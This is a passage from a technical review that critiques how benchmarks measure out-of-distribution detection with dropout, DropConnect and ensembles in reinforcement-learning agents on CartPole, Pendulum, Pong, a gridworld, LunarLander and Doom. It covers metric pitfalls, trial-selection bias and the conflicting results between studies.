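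Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to reward clear separation. It averages the false-positive and false-negative rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so lower is better. But it needs scores between 0 and 1, and the spread of Q-values has no upper limit. Dividing the ten spreads by the largest one gives an AUTC of 0.36. If the largest spread were 246 instead of 24.6, the AUTC would worsen to 0.40, because dividing by it would bring all the other scores closer to zero.

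### Labels, time steps and episodes

Labeling every observation from an altered environment as OOD limits the highest possible AUC. Suppose 30% of those observations are indistinguishable from familiar ones. Even an ideal detector can do no better than chance on them, so its AUC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A low AUC can therefore be due to the labels as much as to the detector.

Detection results also depend on whether researchers score single time steps or whole episodes. Suppose single steps have an AUC of 0.70 under the equal-variance model, and an episode's score is the average over its steps. If an episode contains as much information as four independent steps, averaging halves the standard deviation, which doubles d′ and raises the AUC to 0.85. With 25 independent steps, the AUC would exceed 0.99. But if each step can trigger an alarm, longer episodes are more likely to include a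 false one. If 1% of familiar steps trigger false alarms independently of one another, 99% of fault-free episodes of 500 steps will include at least one.

The steps within an episode are not independent. Neighboring observations in CartPole are a fiftieth of a second apart and nearly identical, so 500 steps from one episode contain much less information than 500 independent observations would. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an AUC assumes independent observations. For exponentially distributed scores and an AUC of 0.88, it gives 0.011 with 500 observations in each group and 0.08 with 10. A comparison of one normal episode with one altered episode may be closer to the case with 10 observations, even if each episode has 500 steps.

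Mittag and colleagues deal with this by calculating the metrics for each episode and resampling whole episodes to get confidence intervals. They also compare each faulty step with the same time step of a fault-free episode, because scores can drift during an episode.

Calculating an AUC for each agent or episode can give a different result from pooling all the scores. Suppose one agent has a spread of 1 for a familiar observation and 2 for an unfamiliar one, while a second agent, with larger Q-values, has spreads of 10 and 20. Each agent has an AUC of 1, but pooling their scores gives an AUC of 0.75 because the first agent's unfamiliar observation scores below the second agent's familiar one. Separate AUCs are appropriate if each agent will have its own threshold, and a pooled AUC is appropriate if all agents must share one.

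### The best trial and the average trial

Researchers often repeat an experiment several times and report either the best result or the mean. Reporting the best result favors methods whose results vary more. Suppose method A has AUCs that average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and method B averages 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the results are normally distributed, the best of five trials will be about 0.79 for A and 0.76 for B, so A appears better. Picking the best result across many altered environments inflates it further. With 20 environments of equal difficulty and five independent trials on each, method A's best AUC would be about 0.90.

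Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro report the best of five trials in their main tables and the means in an appendix. The mean better predicts how a newly built detector will perform. The best result is useful if the designer can identify the best agent in advance, using OOD data separate from the final test.

The spread of AUC across trials also depends on whether each trial reruns the same trained agent or trains a new one. Reruns show how the AUC varies with starting positions and, for dropout and DropConnect, random masks. Training new agents also shows how it varies with the initial weights and the experience each agent collects. If the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.08 across newly trained agents but 0.02 across reruns of one agent, five reruns will make the result look far more reliable than it is. The confidence intervals that Mittag and colleagues report leave out the variation between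 trained agents, since they used one trained agent throughout.

Five new trials of a five-member ensemble require training 25 networks. A researcher might save time by drawing several ensembles from a pool of ten networks, but any two ensembles would then usually share members, so their AUCs would tend to vary less than those of independently trained ensembles.

### Testing only where the agent fails

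Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested detectors only on altered environments where the agent fails, which focuses the test on changes that matter. But this can raise the AUC, because a failing agent often reaches positions and speeds it rarely encountered in training. Suppose an agent fails in 4 of 10 altered environments, and its detector has an AUC of 0.90 on those 4 and 0.60 on the other 6. The average over all 10 is 0.72, so testing only on the failures raises the reported AUC by 0.18.

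The selection can also make comparisons between methods unfair. A dropout agent and an ensemble learn different policies, so they may fail in different environments. If each method's test includes only its own agent's failures, a higher AUC may mean that its agent failed on changes that were easier to detect. Using every environment where at least one agent fails would give all methods the same test.

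On CartPole, selecting failures could also lower the AUC. An episode ends when the pole falls, so a quick failure produces few observations. Most of them may come from the first moments, when the pole is still nearly upright and the readings resemble those from training.

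## The three methods compared on CartPole, Pendulum and Pong

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro published their benchmark at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021. They concluded that ensembles detect out-of-distribution observations best and with the least variable results. Some of the results on Pong support this. But the ensemble and DropConnect tied on CartPole, and no method did much better than chance on Pendulum. No altered environment has scores for both the ensemble and dropout, so the benchmark doesn't compare them directly.

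### How the benchmark works

| Task | Algorithm | Actions | What changes | Methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | DQN | Push left or right | Physical parameters | All three |
| Pendulum | DDPG | Any torque from −2 to 2 | Physical parameters | All three |
| Pong | DQN | A few joystick moves | Images | DropConnect, ensemble |

For each method, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained an agent in the standard environment and chose altered versions in which that agent failed. They ran five trials, using the AUC to compare the spread on observations from the standard and altered versions.

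Each method therefore has its own agent, which produces its own test observations. Under the same altered physics, a dropout agent might drift off the track while an ensemble drops the pole, so the two methods would be tested on different observations. If the ensemble then has the higher AUC, its uncertainty estimate may be better, or its failures may produce observations that differ more from the training data.

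*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, which Danesh and Fern published about five months earlier, had already avoided this problem. It used one trained policy per environment to record 10,000 normal episodes and 1,000 for each kind of anomaly, so every detector could score the same recordings. This benchmark already included CartPole, though Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro wrote that the field lacked benchmarks. *DEEDEE* describes it as more extensive than theirs.

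A fair test of the three methods would need to evaluate them on the same recordings and train all their networks on the same experience. Here, as with separately trained ensemble members, the networks learned from different experience, so one might produce high uncertainty on another agent's normal episodes.

### CartPole

Of the altered versions of CartPole, only the one with a longer pole has results for two methods. According to a comment in the University of Leoben's copy of the code, the simulator's length setting is half the pole's length, so raising it from 0.5 to 2 lengthens the pole from 1 meter to 4.

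| Pole length 2 | Best of five trials | Mean of five | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 | 0.856 |
| DropConnect | 0.987 | 0.880 | 0.853 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For example, the best of the five ensemble trials is 0.993 and the mean is 0.883, so the other four average 0.856. Judging by the false-alarm rates in the previous section, the best trial would work very well as an alarm, but the average trial would work poorly.

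The gap between the best and mean AUC also sets a lower limit on how much the trials varied. The standard deviation is smallest, at about 0.06 for each method, if the other four trials all had the same AUC. With five trials each, the standard error of the difference between the ensemble and DropConnect means is therefore at least 0.038. The observed difference is 0.003, less than a tenth of that, so these results give no reason to prefer the ensemble to DropConnect.

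Dropout's mean AUCs on CartPole were between about 0.69 and 0.71, well below 0.88, but they were measured on different alterations. The alterations most likely differ because detection was tested only where the agent fails. The scores are therefore not enough to tell whether dropout is a worse detector or its alterations were harder to detect.

The longer pole may well be an easy alteration to detect. An agent that starts with everything at zero and keeps pushing right drops the standard pole after 9 steps, when the cart is moving at about 1.8 meters per second. The longer pole falls more slowly and takes about 18 steps to reach the same 12-degree limit, and by then the cart is moving at about 3.5 meters per second. A real agent would change direction, but it would also have more time to build up unusual speeds before the episode ended. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for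 the current version of the simulator, sets no limit on the cart's velocity or the pole's angular velocity, so these readings can go far beyond the familiar range.

Detecting such readings might not require a neural network. A competent agent keeps the cart slow, so a detector that flagged high cart speeds could perhaps match the ensemble. The benchmark evaluates only three uncertainty methods and doesn't include a simple baseline, such as distance from the average training observation. Its AUCs therefore can't show whether using the agent's uncertainty works better than checking the sensor readings directly. Mittag and colleagues include such a distance, the Mahalanobis distance, among their detectors.

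Short episodes are another source of variation. The standard simulator draws each of the four starting values at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and an agent that fails quickly produces only a few dozen observations before the next random start. Two runs of the same agent can therefore have noticeably different AUCs, particularly if each trial covers few episodes. The large gap between the best and mean AUCs could arise even without differences between trained agents.

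### Pendulum

Pendulum consists of a rigid arm hinged at one end, with a motor at the hinge. The agent has to swing the arm upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift the arm directly from its lowest point, so the agent must first swing it back and forth to build up speed. According to Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, the agent observes the cosine and sine of the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity, and the reward at each step is

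r = −(θ² + 0.1 × velocity² + 0.001 × torque²).

In Pendulum, the best possible reward per step is zero, for an arm standing still and upright without any torque, and the worst is about −16.3. Every episode lasts 200 steps, unlike in CartPole, so an agent that fails produces as many observations as one that succeeds.

Dropout and DropConnect have scores for three of the same alterations. The simulator's defaults are a gravity of 10, a mass of 1 and a length of 1.

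| Alteration | Dropout, mean AUC | DropConnect, mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity 50 | 0.661 | 0.586 |
| Mass 5 | 0.684 | 0.596 |
| Length 5 | 0.614 | 0.636 |
| Average | 0.653 | 0.606 |

Dropout leads by 0.075 on gravity and 0.088 on mass, and DropConnect leads by 0.022 on length. The ensemble's two mean AUCs, 0.602 and 0.573, are lower than all of dropout's scores, but they come from different alterations, so the gap is little evidence of which of the two methods is better. The same is true of dropout's lower scores on CartPole.

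None of these detectors would be very useful as an alarm. Even at the highest score, 0.684, a threshold that catches 95% of OOD observations would also flag 83% of familiar ones under the equal-variance model.

### Why Pendulum is harder

The equation of motion helps to explain the low scores. In the version of the simulator that PyTorch uses in its documentation, the angular acceleration is

(3g / 2l) sin θ + 3u / (ml²),

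where g is gravity, l is the length, m is the mass and u is the torque. Gravity contributes the first term and the motor the second. The table gives both terms at their largest, along with the speed that the arm would reach if it fell from upright to its lowest point without any torque.

| Version | Largest acceleration from gravity (rad/s²) | Largest acceleration from motor (rad/s²) | Speed at the lowest point (rad/s) |
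|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 | 6 | 7.7 |
| Gravity 50 | 75 | 6 | 17.3, cut to 8 |
| Mass 5 | 15 | 1.2 | 7.7 |
| Length 5 | 3 | 0.24 | 3.5 |

All three alterations make the motor five times weaker relative to gravity. At full torque, the motor can hold the arm still at up to 24 degrees from upright in the standard version, but only up to about 5 degrees in the altered versions. Unsurprisingly, an agent trained on the standard version fails in all three.

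Even when the agent fails, though, its individual observations remain familiar. Each one consists of the cosine and sine of the arm's angle, which lie between −1 and 1, and its angular velocity, which the simulator caps at 8 radians per second in either direction. Training episodes start at random angles, and in the early ones the untrained agent swings the arm without getting it upright. Failed swings under altered physics produce much the same observations.

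The heavier arm is the clearest example of a change that is hard to detect. Its free fall looks exactly as it did in training, because the mass appears only in the motor's term. One step of full torque changes the velocity by 0.06 radians per second instead of 0.3, but a network that receives one observation at a time cannot detect this. With the longer arm, the velocity in a fall never exceeds 3.5 radians per second, well within the normal range. Only stronger gravity repeatedly pushes the velocity to its limit, and the standard arm already comes close to that limit when it falls.

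Successful and failing agents differ in how often they encounter each observation. A successful agent soon gets the arm upright and holds it there for most of the 200 steps, whereas a failing agent keeps swinging it. If the training data still include many observations of a swinging arm, an accurate measure of epistemic uncertainty should be low in both cases, and its AUC would be close to 0.5. A mean AUC of 0.6 might then be due more to the labels than to the detector.

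Input size may partly explain the order of Dropout's scores, but it can't be the whole explanation. Dropout scored lowest on the longer arm, which moves slowly and so gives small velocity readings, as expected if the spread of its predictions partly measures input size. DropConnect scored highest on that alteration, even though the two methods have the same variance for a single linear output. The differences in scores may also be too small to need explaining.

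### Scoring the torque or the Q-value

CartPole and Pendulum also differ in the training algorithm and the kind of action, which affects what the spread means. With DDPG, a detector can use the spread of either the actor network's torque or the critic network's Q-value for that torque. The choice could change the AUC considerably.

Actors usually keep the torque within its limits by passing it through a tanh function, which levels off at both ends. Suppose the torque is 2 tanh(z), and dropout raises z by 0.5 in half the passes and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half. If z is 0 without dropout, the torque switches between 0.92 and −0.92, so the spread is 0.92. If z is 3, the torque switches between 1.973 and 1.996, so the spread is 0.012. Dropout changes z by the same amount in both cases, but the second spread is almost eighty times smaller.

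This could reverse the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar observations on Pendulum. An agent holding the arm upright makes small corrections, so z stays near 0, where the spread is most sensitive. An agent struggling with a heavy arm may apply full torque most of the time, which hides any disagreement about how hard to push.

The torques of an ensemble can also differ widely on a familiar observation. When the arm hangs straight down, swinging it left first is as good as swinging it right first, so separately trained agents can learn to start in different directions. If three members output a torque of 2 and two output −2, the spread is 1.96, close to the maximum, even though both torques are equally good. The members' Q-values might still agree, since both directions lead to the same reward.

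Scoring the critic avoids these problems, but the score again depends on the size of the Q-values, which affects the two tasks in opposite ways. In CartPole, a balanced pole has a much higher value than a falling one. In Pendulum, with a discount factor of 0.99, an upright arm has a value of about 0, and an arm that hangs still forever has a value of about −987. If the spread grew in proportion to the size of the Q-value, failing agents would have a low spread on CartPole and a high one on Pendulum. Detection would then be easier on Pendulum, but the AUCs are higher on CartPole, so this effect alone does not explain the results.

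The lower scores on Pendulum could thus be due to DDPG, continuous actions, the scored output, the bounded observations or the choice of alterations. Changing one of these at a time would help to separate them. Training a DQN on Pendulum with a few fixed torques would change the algorithm and the output but keep the physics and the observations the same.

### Pong

In Pong, an early video game, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent sees the game as images. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro corrupted these images and left the game's rules unchanged, so all the alterations are sensory changes. They used the imagecorruptions software package, which offers each corruption at several severity levels. According to the documentation of imgaug, an image-processing library, the package derives from code that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich wrote to test image classifiers.

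YAMLE, another software library, includes an adaptation of the same code that shows what each corruption does to an image:

- Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.08 at the mildest level and 0.38 at the most severe.
- Motion blur smears the image along a line at a randomly chosen angle.
- Pixelation shrinks the image, to 60% of its width and height at the mildest level and 25% at the most severe, and then enlarges it again.

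The ensemble had a higher AUC than DropConnect on two of the following three corruptions:

| Corruption | Ensemble, mean AUC | DropConnect, mean AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.897 | 0.695 | +0.202 |
| Mild pixelation | 0.823 | 0.589 | +0.234 |
| Mild noise | 0.635 | 0.681 | −0.046 |

The leads on blur and pixelation are the best evidence for ensembles in the benchmark. They are much larger than any difference between methods on the same alteration of CartPole or Pendulum, and both methods used the same algorithm and were tested on the same kind of corruption. However, under the equal-variance model, a detector with an AUC of 0.897 would still raise false alarms on 44% of familiar observations at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD ones.

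The results on noise are more surprising, because noise in Pong is easy to detect by other means. The playing field is a single color, so most pixels in a clean frame have exactly the same value, and even the mildest noise changes thousands of them. Counting the pixels that match the background color would separate clean frames from noisy ones almost perfectly, but both methods had AUCs below 0.7.

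The benchmark includes only corruptions that made the agent fail, so the noise must have changed the Q-values enough to alter the agent's choices at important moments, without making the predictions disagree much more than usual. It therefore can't have fully cancelled out in the network's first layer, which combines many pixels at a time. In Pong, a small change may be enough, because the Q-values of different moves are often close together. An error shared by all the members can change which move looks best without changing the spread of their predictions.

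### Worse images, lower scores

The ensemble's AUC fell as blur and pixelation became more severe. Ideally it would rise, since badly damaged images are less like the training data than slightly damaged ones. A detector that misses severe damage would be dangerous to rely on, even if it detects mild damage.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) suggests an explanation. It reports that a network's predictions often converge toward a constant as inputs move further from the training data. This constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a network trained with squared error, as many Q-networks are, that would be the average of its training targets.

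If several ensemble members have learned to play Pong about equally well, their average targets should be similar. They would then output similar Q-values for a severely corrupted image, because each would fall back on roughly its average target. The following invented Q-values show how this would affect the spread.

| Member | Clean image | Mild blur | Severe blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
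| 2 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Spread | 0.014 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The spread for the severely blurred image is only slightly higher than for the clean one, so ordinary variation among clean images could easily hide the difference. The members' average prediction falls from 0.92 to 0.61, but the spread doesn't measure this drop.

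Blur and pixelation probably have this effect because they remove information from the image. With the settings in YAMLE, a ball two pixels wide that is blurred horizontally keeps about 26% of its contrast with the background at the mildest level and about 6% at the most severe. Pixelation at the most severe level replaces each block of four by four pixels in an 84-by-84 image with its average, so a ball that covers four of those sixteen pixels keeps a quarter of its contrast. When the ball and paddles have nearly vanished, the network's filters have little to respond to, and its predictions depend mainly on fixed offsets.

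On CartPole, by contrast, unfamiliar observations tend to have larger values, which can raise the spread. An ensemble that does well when values are too large may do badly when information is missing. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* did not test this ensemble, so its explanation remains a hypothesis here.

The agent's own behavior could also lower the AUC. With badly damaged images, it may leave its paddle in a corner and lose every point in the same way. Most of its observations would then be nearly identical, and if the members happen to agree about that one situation, the AUC will be low however unfamiliar the images are. To distinguish the two explanations, one could record a game played with clean images, corrupt copies of its frames at each level, and compute the spread on the copies. All levels would then show the same moments. Mittag and colleagues corrupt stored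 recordings in this way for sensory changes.

### Five identical trials

All five ensemble trials on pixelated Pong images gave identical AUCs, so the standard deviation is zero and the best trial equals the mean (0.823 for mild pixelation).

The AUCs of five separately trained ensembles would almost never all match to three decimal places. Even with a standard deviation of only 0.02, this would happen about once in 14 million attempts. The five trials were most likely repeated runs of one trained ensemble, though this is an inference from the scores and from how the corruption works.

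Rerunning the same ensemble on pixelated Pong would give the same AUC every time if the game and the agent add no randomness of their own, because pixelation is deterministic and the ensemble's members stay fixed after training. Noise and motion blur draw new random numbers on each run, so the ensemble's scores on those corruptions would vary slightly. DropConnect draws new masks at every step, so its scores would vary between reruns on any corruption, including pixelation.

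If the inference is right, the ensemble's AUC of 0.823 was measured on a single trained ensemble. An ensemble trained from different starting weights might score 0.75 or 0.88, and five reruns of the same ensemble cannot narrow that range. The lead of 0.234 over DropConnect is large enough that other ensembles may well beat DropConnect too, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

The inference also weakens the claim that ensembles give more consistent results. A trained ensemble adds no randomness when it is rerun, whereas DropConnect adds some at every step. The ensemble will therefore tend to look more consistent, even if training a new one would change its AUC just as much.

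On CartPole, where the starting positions are random, even reruns should give different scores, and the ensemble's AUC did vary substantially.

### Are ensembles the best of the three?

Only comparisons on the same altered environment can say much about the methods, and they leave one pair out entirely:

| Pair | Results on the same alteration |
|---|---|
| Ensemble and dropout | None |
| Ensemble and DropConnect | Level on CartPole; ensemble ahead on blur and mild pixelation in Pong; DropConnect ahead on mild noise |
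| Dropout and DropConnect | On Pendulum, dropout ahead on gravity and mass, DropConnect slightly ahead on length |

The evidence for preferring ensembles to DropConnect comes from image corruptions in one video game, Pong. The preference is reasonable because the differences are large and agree with evidence from image classification that separately trained networks disagree in more varied ways than altered copies of one network. But the image-classification results concern supervised learning, and the Pong results may come from a single ensemble.

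The case for ensembles over dropout is much weaker. The ensemble's result is higher than dropout's on CartPole (0.88 versus 0.69 to 0.71) but lower on Pendulum (0.57 to 0.60 versus 0.61 to 0.68), and neither comparison uses the same alteration for both methods. If both comparisons were reliable, they would show that ensembles are better on CartPole and dropout is better on Pendulum, which is not what Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded.

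The main tables report the best of five trials, which makes the ensemble look stronger than its mean results do. Its mean AUC ranges from 0.573 on one version of Pendulum to 0.897 on blurred Pong images, so choosing an ensemble does not guarantee good detection on a new task.

Ensembles don't need a search for a workable drop rate. Someone with enough computing power might choose an ensemble for that reason, even if its AUC were no higher than that of MC Dropout or MC DropConnect.

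The benchmark's conclusion nevertheless influenced a later thesis that Valdenegro-Toro supervised, *Out of Distribution Detection in a DQN using Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Sharma, 2023). Sharma tested dropout and ensembles because the benchmark had ranked them as generally the best. On the video game Doom, dropout worked to some extent, but the ensemble was more uncertain about the familiar version of the game than about the altered one.

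## Dropout against ensembles in a gridworld, LunarLander and Doom

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's benchmark has no altered environment with scores for both dropout and an ensemble. Three smaller studies compared the two directly, with conflicting results. Ensembles did better in two studies by Andreas Sedlmeier and colleagues, on a gridworld and on LunarLander, while dropout did better in Dhruvs Sharma's bachelor's thesis, on the video game Doom. The researchers also built their ensembles differently, which may explain more of the conflict than the tasks do.

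### A gridworld with the sides swapped

In their 2019 study, Sedlmeier and colleagues used a grid 12 cells wide and 4 cells high, with a wall between its left and right halves. The agent starts in a random cell on the left and has to reach a random goal cell on the right. It receives a reward of -1 for each step and +100 for reaching the goal. In the test environment, the agent starts on the right and the goal is on the left.

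The agent observes three layers of zeros and ones, which mark its position, the goal and the walls. Sedlmeier and colleagues trained Q-networks with ordinary dropout, Concrete Dropout (which learns its own dropout rate), bootstrap heads, or bootstrap heads with randomized priors. They used ten passes for dropout and ten heads for the bootstrap. At intervals over 10,000 training episodes, they measured the average spread for the chosen actions on both grids over 30 evaluation runs.

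The spread of the bootstrap heads fell on the training grid as the agent gained experience, and it was higher on the swapped grid throughout training. The priors widened this gap. With both versions of dropout, the spread was sometimes higher on the swapped grid, especially early on, but later in training it was higher on the training grid. A late reversal is worse than an early one because an agent is normally used after training.

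These averages don't show how much the scores for single observations overlap. The 30 runs differ only in where the agent and goal are placed, not in how the agent was trained.

The first of the four assumptions holds on the swapped grid, because the goal is in cells where it never appeared in training. The bootstrap heads' spread was higher there, as the second and third assumptions require. Dropout failed on the same task, so it most likely violates the third assumption, that spread tracks epistemic uncertainty.

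Sedlmeier and colleagues left open whether this is a general problem with dropout or a result of their environment. The gridworld does put dropout at a disadvantage, because every observation contains one agent, one goal and the same walls. Unfamiliar observations therefore don't stand out by their magnitude, whereas on CartPole they often do.

The reversal could also come from masking the inputs. Their dropout network hides each input in 5% of passes, including the one that marks the goal. On the training grid, the Q-values depend heavily on the goal's position, so hiding the goal changes them a lot. On the swapped grid, the goal is in a cell whose input was always zero in training, so the weights from that cell received no training signal and hiding the goal may change the Q-values little. For a linear unit with a weight of 20 on a familiar goal cell and 0.1 on an unfamiliar one, the goal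 would contribute 4.6 to the spread in the familiar cell and 0.02 in the unfamiliar one.

This would explain why the order reversed only after the network had learned to use the goal's position. Restricting dropout to the hidden layers would be an easy way to test this hypothesis.

### How UBOOD sets its threshold

A year later, the same group turned the idea into a complete detector called UBOOD (uncertainty-based out-of-distribution classification). Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate its threshold from familiar observations alone:

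threshold = mean uncertainty + standard deviation of the uncertainty.

The five invented familiar spreads in the section on AUC were 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 5.2. Their mean is 2.1 and their standard deviation is 1.6, so the threshold would be 3.7. The detector would flag three of the five OOD spreads (6.0, 9.4 and 24.6) and one familiar one (5.2), for an F1 of 0.67.

A single outlier can make this rule fail. If the largest familiar spread were 52 instead of 5.2, the threshold would rise to about 32, and the detector would miss all five OOD observations. Its F1 would be 0, although its AUC would still be 0.76. A low F1 can therefore come from a poor threshold as well as a poor ranking.

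The rule also produces many false alarms. If uncertainty on familiar observations is normally distributed, about 16% of these observations exceed the threshold, or about 80 in an episode of 500 steps. Under any distribution, the share is at most half. The threshold in the robot-arm study allowed only 1% false alarms.

### New goals and new landing pads

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested UBOOD on the gridworld and on LunarLander, using Concrete Dropout with 40 or 80 passes and ten bootstrap heads with or without priors. On the gridworld, they changed the environment in steps, each moving the range of starting columns one cell to the right and the range of goal columns one cell to the left.

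In the standard LunarLander, the landing pad never moves, so the agent's observation doesn't include its position. Sedlmeier and colleagues let its position vary and added the pad's left edge, right edge and height to the observation. During training, the pad was always in the upper left of the screen. In five test versions, they moved it step by step toward the lower right. The physics and the sensors stayed the same, so good detection here doesn't imply that UBOOD would detect stronger gravity or a faulty sensor.

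| Method | F1, gridworld | F1, LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete Dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |
| Bootstrap heads | 0.674 to 0.958, with or without priors | Lower than with priors |
| Bootstrap heads with priors | 0.674 to 0.958, with or without priors | Up to 0.903 |

To see what these scores mean, suppose a test has equal numbers of familiar and OOD observations and the detector falsely flags 16% of the familiar ones. Then

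F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + 0.16).

The best LunarLander score, 0.903, would mean the detector caught about 95% of OOD observations. Dropout's LunarLander scores would mean it caught 19% to 37%. A random score would catch 16%, for an F1 of 0.24, so dropout was only a little better than chance. Its worst gridworld score, 0.020, would mean it caught about 1%, which suggests another reversal.

The assumptions behind this calculation can't all hold on the gridworld, where the bootstrap heads reached an F1 of 0.958. With 16% false alarms and equal numbers of OOD and familiar observations, even a detector that caught every OOD observation would have an F1 of only 0.93. Either the heads raised fewer false alarms or the test contained more OOD observations than familiar ones. The second is plausible because an agent that can't find its goal may wander for a long time.

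The F1 scores of the bootstrap heads rose as the environment changed more, which Sedlmeier and colleagues present as a strength. Part of the rise may come from the labels, since many episodes in the milder versions are still familiar. If the goals are evenly distributed, 80% of those in the mildest gridworld version are in columns where goals also appeared in training. This share falls by 20 points with each version and reaches zero in the fifth. On LunarLander, about 56% of pads in the mildest version are within the training range, 22% in the next, and none after that. The first assumption therefore fails here for every method. A good detector should leave many of the mildly changed episodes unflagged, but F1 counts each of these as a miss.

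Dropout's scores showed no clear relation to the size of the change, so the labels don't explain its failure. More forward passes don't solve the problem either. Sedlmeier and colleagues found that increasing the number from 40 to 80 helped only somewhat.

They also compared uncertainty with the agent's reward on the gridworld. The uncertainty of the bootstrap heads with priors rose as the reward fell, which would make it useful as a warning of failure. Dropout's uncertainty dropped sharply between the second and third versions, even though the reward fell there too.

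As a possible reason, they cite a study of image classifiers that attributed dropout's weaker results to the reduced capacity of each masked copy of the network and to the copies being more alike than separately trained networks. They did not test either cause on their agents.

The bootstrap heads did well, but a much simpler detector could have done better on the larger changes. The horizontal position of the pad's center was always below 5 in training and always 5 or more in the last three LunarLander versions, so checking that number alone would have separated those versions from training perfectly.

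### A later test of dropout in UBOOD

Prashant and colleagues tested UBOOD again in 2025, using ordinary dropout and agents trained with an actor-critic algorithm. They calculated separate AUCs for states the agent had rarely visited in an unchanged environment and for environments with altered physical parameters.

| Environment | Dropout, rare states | Dropout, altered physics | DropConnect, rare states | DropConnect, altered physics |
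|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.583 | 0.610 | 0.548 |
| Ant | 0.877 | 0.376 | 0.606 | 0.641 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.614 | 0.598 | 0.625 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.669 | 0.694 | 0.750 |

Dropout averaged 0.83 on rare states but only 0.56 on altered physics, and on Ant its ranking was reversed. The difference fits the first assumption, because rare states are unfamiliar by definition, while altered physics can produce ordinary observations.

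Dropout's high scores on rare states conflict with the earlier finding that it fails in UBOOD. Input size might explain part of the conflict, because the rare states include high speeds on Pendulum and LunarLander, which produce large input values, whereas a goal in a new cell does not. But DropConnect, which can respond to input size in the same way, scored much lower on the same kind of states, so other differences between the networks must also matter. Prashant and colleagues did not test an ensemble of Q-networks, so their results don't show whether one would have outperformed dropout.

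### Doom with new graphics

Sharma used a simple scenario from Doom. The agent stands at one wall of a square room and has to shoot a monster near the opposite wall. It can move left, move right and shoot, in any combination. The reward is -1 for each step, -5 for each missed shot and 101 for killing the monster. An episode ends when the monster dies or after 300 steps.

Sharma trained the agents with graphics from Freedoom, a free replacement for Doom's artwork, and tested them with the original Doom II graphics. The monster, walls and floor look different, but the room and the rules are the same, so this is a sensory change. One agent used dropout with a rate of 0.2, and the other was a five-member ensemble. Each played 20 test episodes.

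| | Dropout, familiar graphics | Dropout, new graphics | Ensemble, familiar graphics | Ensemble, new graphics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Q-value of the chosen action | 72.6 | 10.8 | 84.2 | 8.9 |
| Average spread | 8.3 | 10.2 | 168.6 | 20.0 |
| Spread divided by Q-value | 11% | 94% | 200% | 225% |

Dropout's AUC was 0.68. The thesis gives the ensemble's AUC as 0.0009 in the text, where it explains the figure as a 0.09% chance, and as 0.09 in a table, where a percent sign is probably missing. Either way, the ensemble ranked almost every familiar observation above the unfamiliar ones.

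Sharma calls this result unexpected and leaves the cause to future research. The thesis does mention that the ensemble members' rewards did not converge when Sharma trained them independently.

One possible explanation is the size of the Q-values. The ensemble's average Q-value fell by about 89% with the new graphics, and its spread by about 88%. Dividing the spread by the Q-value would put the two averages in the right order, with the new graphics only slightly higher. Dropout's spread rose even though its Q-values fell, so the same division would separate its two averages much more clearly, though Sharma didn't calculate an AUC for this.

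At least one ensemble member must also have predicted more reward than the game can give, which shows that something went wrong in training. An agent can earn at most about 100 in an episode. If five predictions average 84.2 and none is above 100, their standard deviation can be at most about 32, with four predictions of 100 and one of 21. The ensemble's standard deviation was 168.6, more than five times that limit.

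A single faulty member could produce almost exactly the values in the table. If it predicted 421 and the other four members predicted 0, the average would be 84.2 and the standard deviation 168.4. Other combinations would also fit, and the members' separate predictions would show which is right. If one member's huge Q-values did dominate the spread, the reversal probably occurred because the new graphics no longer triggered those values, so the spread collapsed.

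The first assumption holds because the new graphics change the whole image. The third assumption failed for the ensemble, because its spread on familiar images largely measured faulty training. Dropout's main problem was the fourth assumption, since its average spread was only slightly higher with the new graphics. Its AUC of 0.68 is too low for a useful alarm, as were its similar scores on Pendulum.

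Even dropout's modest AUC may overstate how well it recognizes new graphics. Its episodes lasted at most 71 steps with the familiar graphics but could last 300 with the new ones, so many of the OOD observations come from later time steps than any familiar one. In the failed episodes, the dropout agent went to the left wall and kept firing and missing, which produced long series of similar images. If the spread drifts over time or is unusually high at that wall, the AUC reflects that as well as the change in graphics. Mittag and colleagues report that another detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when they compared faulty and fault-free scores at the same time steps. Restricting the Doom comparison to the first 71 steps would be a simple check.

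Sharma's thesis is a small student project that tested one scenario and one change of graphics, so it is weak evidence that dropout detects unfamiliar observations better than a well-trained ensemble. It provides stronger evidence that an ensemble can fail completely if nobody checks its members. The reversal doesn't occur in every Q-value ensemble, since the one in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* had about ten times the variance on unfamiliar inputs.

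### Shared and separate training

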